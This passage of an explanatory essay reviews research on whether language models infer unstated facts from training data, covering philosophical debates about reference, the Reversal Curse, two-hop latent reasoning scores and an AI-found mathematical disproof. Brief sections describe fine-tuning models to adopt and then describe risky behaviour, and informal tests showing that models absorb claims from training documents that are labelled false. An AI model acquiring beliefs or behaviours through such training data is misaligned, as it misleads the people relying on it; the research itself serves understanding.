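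Gomes and Shyam think that using information to make accurate inferences is enough for meaning. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that any knowledge can serve as evidence if it leads to further knowledge, even if nobody perceived it directly. Kepler inferred his laws from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton then used Kepler's laws as evidence for his law of gravity. Nobody can perceive quarks unaided, so Gomes and Shyam ask why an octopus that learns about the islands only from messages should be in a worse position than a physicist. By their standard, a model that infers from distances that a city is Paris, and then infers what food is local there, knows something about Paris.

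Gomes and Shyam's argument is weakest where it moves from usefulness to knowledge. They conclude that AI systems had knowledge because people learned from the systems' results in chess and protein folding, but people also learn from thermometers without crediting them with knowledge. The case is stronger for the fine-tuned models than for a thermometer, because the models used the inferred fact to answer further questions. Still, calling their internal state a true belief about Paris assumes that the state is about Paris, which is the point in dispute.

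The steering vectors bear more directly on Bender and Koller's argument that a network's internal representations lack the interpretations that conventional meanings need. Adding a vector at the codename makes the model answer as if the codename stood for a particular function, which is a reason to interpret the resulting state as standing for that function. The reason would be stronger if researchers could find the same state in every run.

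Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that reference does not depend on this kind of internal detail. They imagine a man called Luke who first hears of the mathematician Peano by reading a single sentence, which falsely claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Even so, Luke can now use the name to refer to Peano. The name is connected to the person through its history in a community of speakers, and language models learn their words from that community. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a similar idea to very simple text generators. Even an n-gram model that copies long passages produces meaningful words, because they are causally connected to the originals.

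On this theory, a model's word "Paris" referred to Paris before any fine-tuning. "City 50337" would also refer to Paris, because the researchers chose it as a label for Paris and passed it on through the training documents. A model that said City 50337 was Tokyo would be making a false claim about Paris. Correct answers would then show that the models had identified what the codename referred to, but would have no bearing on whether it referred to anything.

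Even so, this kind of theory may require an intention. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, the philosopher Saul Kripke held that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. Luke can be wrong about everything Peano did, but he must intend the name to refer to the person others use it for. The dispute then returns to communicative intent in Bender's sense, which the fine-tuning experiments did not measure. A model that intended to follow the researchers' usage would call City 50337 Paris, but so would a model without intentions if training had made that answer probable.

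## Later tests of inference from training data

If models' ability to infer facts from training data is brittle, it should appear only under conditions close to those of the 2024 experiments. Later studies varied the kind of fact, the direction of the question and the number of facts a model had to combine. The results were mixed, and success often depended on what the model had already learned in pretraining.

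### Models that describe their own behavior

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Evans and coauthors tested whether models could infer a pattern in their own behavior. They trained models to make risky financial choices. According to *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans's 2026 primer, the models then described themselves as "risk-loving", even though the training data never mentioned "risk".

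Bozoukov and colleagues repeated this with an open model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained it on choices such as one between a small guaranteed reward and a 50% chance of a large one, with the gamble counted as correct. The model's answers all fitted this training when the researchers asked whether it preferred risk or safety, how it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100.

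A model that answered "risk" to everything would have done equally well, but steering with the insecure-code vector rarely produced such answers, so the questions alone don't explain the result. Models scored lower on the "ring" and "spring" tasks, where some questions were harder, such as naming a film with the secret word in its title.

The researchers' term "self-awareness" may be too strong. Training could have made the concept of risk more active in general, which would make the models more likely both to choose the gamble and to use the word "risk". The sample questions were all about the model itself, so they can't rule this out. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt context-specific "personas" rather than have a unified awareness. On either account, the models could describe the kind of choices they had been trained to make without practice at describing them,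 which is more than one would expect on the brittleness reading.

### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known failure predates "Connecting the Dots". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the description for a name only 0.1%. When the name came first, it scored 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

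The researchers tried larger models, 30 paraphrases of each fact, and extra facts stated in both orders. None of these changes helped. They also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had trained on and the company may have taught it to withhold personal information. Models had no trouble reversing a fact when it was in the prompt.

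The training objective probably explains this failure. If B follows A in a document, training lowers −log p(B | A), but nothing in that document directly rewards a higher p(A | B). A person who learned the sentence as a fact could normally use it in both directions. The failure is therefore good evidence for the brittleness reading, at least for models trained this way.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. A network can evidently store a fact in both directions if it is trained to. Golovneva and colleagues also argue that more ordinary text won't solve the reversal curse, because most facts are rare even in a collection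 as large as the internet.

The models in *Connecting the Dots* could nevertheless work back from a function's output to its input, which is a kind of reversal. Treutlein and his coauthors suggest that the Reversal Curse didn't prevent this because simple functions are not arbitrary links between new names, and because the models already knew from pretraining how to invert a function. A model that has connected "rkadzu" to x + 14 can subtract 14, but no general knowledge leads from "Abyssal Melodies" to Uriah Hawthorne.

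This is a reasonable hypothesis, though they did not test it. It fits less well with their finding that the models could also state which codename belonged to a given function, because a codename is as arbitrary as an invented composer's name. The models may have avoided the reversal by considering codenames one at a time and choosing the one whose function matched.

### Learning an order from pairs

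In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested three basic relations: equality, "less than" and set inclusion. They added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new token. For example, they could train a model on a < b and b < c, then test whether it inferred that a < c.

An earlier version, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, gives detailed results for two small models. When Llama 3 8B was trained on only the facts it needed, its average accuracy was 45%, worse than guessing. All the "less than" statements in its training data were true, and the model had mostly learned to answer yes. It accepted at least 97% of the correct conclusions about items further apart, but rejected only 1% of the statements that put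 two neighboring items in the wrong order. Training on more varied examples, including false statements, raised its average accuracy to 65%, against a baseline of 49%.

With these examples, the model did better on items that were further apart, answering correctly 61% of the time for items two steps apart and 90% of the time for items nine steps apart. If it had worked through the chain one fact at a time, the longer chains should have been harder. People also do better at comparing numbers that are further apart. The learned representations, averaged over ten runs, formed a pattern like the one the model uses for ordinary numbers. Training seems to have placed the new tokens on something like a number line, so the model could compare them directly. The published version likewise concludes that most of the reasoning happens during training.

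The models had therefore inferred an order that no single document stated, but not reliably. On equality, which has no such order, Llama's accuracy fell from 57% at two steps to 45% at four. Shaki and colleagues report that models mostly beat chance but did not reason consistently on every question.

They also propose that the Reversal Curse comes from the word "is", which can express either identity or description. In their tests, Llama 3 8B learned that a = b implies b = a, with 75% accuracy against 50% for guessing. But their questions contained both names and needed only a yes or no, whereas Berglund and colleagues asked the model to produce the missing name. Berglund's team also found the same failure with instructions of the form "Answer with X when you see Y", which don't use "is" to link X and Y, so the ambiguity may contribute but cannot be the whole explanation.

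### Combining two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether a model can combine two facts without writing down the step between them. They taught four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, facts about invented characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

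The dataset had 693 pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the models were also trained on questions that combined the two facts. For the other 243, the models knew each fact and usually combined the two correctly when they could write out a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one.

Where the model stores the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. A transformer processes text layer by layer, so it has to look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than her birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and the models should have answered about half the questions. The researchers also forced the right order by training the marriages into early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but this made almost no difference.

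The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A shared document may let the model answer without reasoning, because "Russ" and "Showing" appear together and the model can link them directly.

The more informative success came from combining a new fact with one from pretraining. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language was Scala. They then asked it who created her favorite language. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the pretraining facts about 65% of the time. Without chain of thought, it correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions, nearly a third of what it could have answered with perfect reasoning. The researchers do not know why having one fact from pretraining makes such a difference.

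The question about City 50337's food has this mixed structure, since only the codename's link to Paris was new. The two-hop study therefore suggests that the 2024 models succeeded partly because they had to learn only one of the two links. It also suggests that they should have had more trouble combining two codenames, and indeed they barely beat the baseline when they had to feed one new function's output into another. The comparison is loose, since the food question was multiple choice and the functions required arithmetic.

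Newer models are much better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. Greenblatt (2025) tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, using questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

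| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four facts. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its results are slightly uncertain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt marked an answer wrong whenever the system returned any written reasoning, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

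The same post reports results that contradict a January 2023 prediction by the researcher Leo Gao that models would continue to struggle with such questions. One of his tests was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got this right in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt also found that models are better at adding several recalled facts than at using one fact to look up the next. The 2024 models were similarly better at adding two new functions than at composing them.

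Evans's primer calls Greenblatt's posts "a notable update on past work". The posts show that weak two-hop reasoning was largely a limitation of older models, and the models Greenblatt tested are themselves about a year old. But he used facts from pretraining, so his results do not show whether current models can combine two facts they learned separately in fine-tuning. The primer still lists the Reversal Curse as a "fundamental limitation".

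These results are stronger evidence against the brittleness reading than against the recombination reading. Someone could find the answer, radon, by combining one passage about Tesla with another about the elements, whereas the *Locations* models had to infer the connecting fact itself from many noisy measurements.

### False associations and ignored denials

A model can also draw conclusions that don't follow. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination*, studied five language models and concluded that their correct inferences from new facts and some of their false ones both come from associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are related. The result looks like reasoning when the concepts are causally linked and is a hallucination when they aren't. This is closer to what a critic would expect of a stochastic parrot. But it doesn't explain away the city result,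 because a model could identify the right association only from the distances and directions.

Models can also learn a claim from a document that denies it. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, on LessWrong, describes informal fine-tuning tests inspired by a 2026 paper on "negation neglect". Putting "The document below is false" before a text did little to stop models from treating it as true. Attributing the text to a known fiction writer worked significantly better, as did having a credible expert call it false. gabeorosan guesses that models respond to the kinds of framing found in their pretraining data, where a bare logical denial is less natural.

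The training objective may again be part of the reason. The model has to predict the words of the false text even when a warning comes first, so training makes those words more likely. A reader who understood the warning would discount everything after it. But the models did not ignore context altogether. Their response to the expert fits earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which, according to Evans's primer, showed that models are more likely to "believe" training statements from reliable sources. The informal tests support a limited version of the brittleness reading, in which models use some cues about truth but can miss one that would be obvious to a person.

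### Original mathematics

The strongest evidence against the recombination reading now comes from mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had not found a disproof in eighty years, so the model could not have copied one. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and a lucky rearrangement of phrases would not have passed their review. A defender of the recombination reading could object that the proof recombines known techniques, but so do most human proofs. The result is much more impressive than naming a hidden city, but it does not show what a model can infer without writing out its reasoning. Such systems can reason at length before they answer, whereas the models in "Connecting the Dots" had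 to answer without chain of thought.
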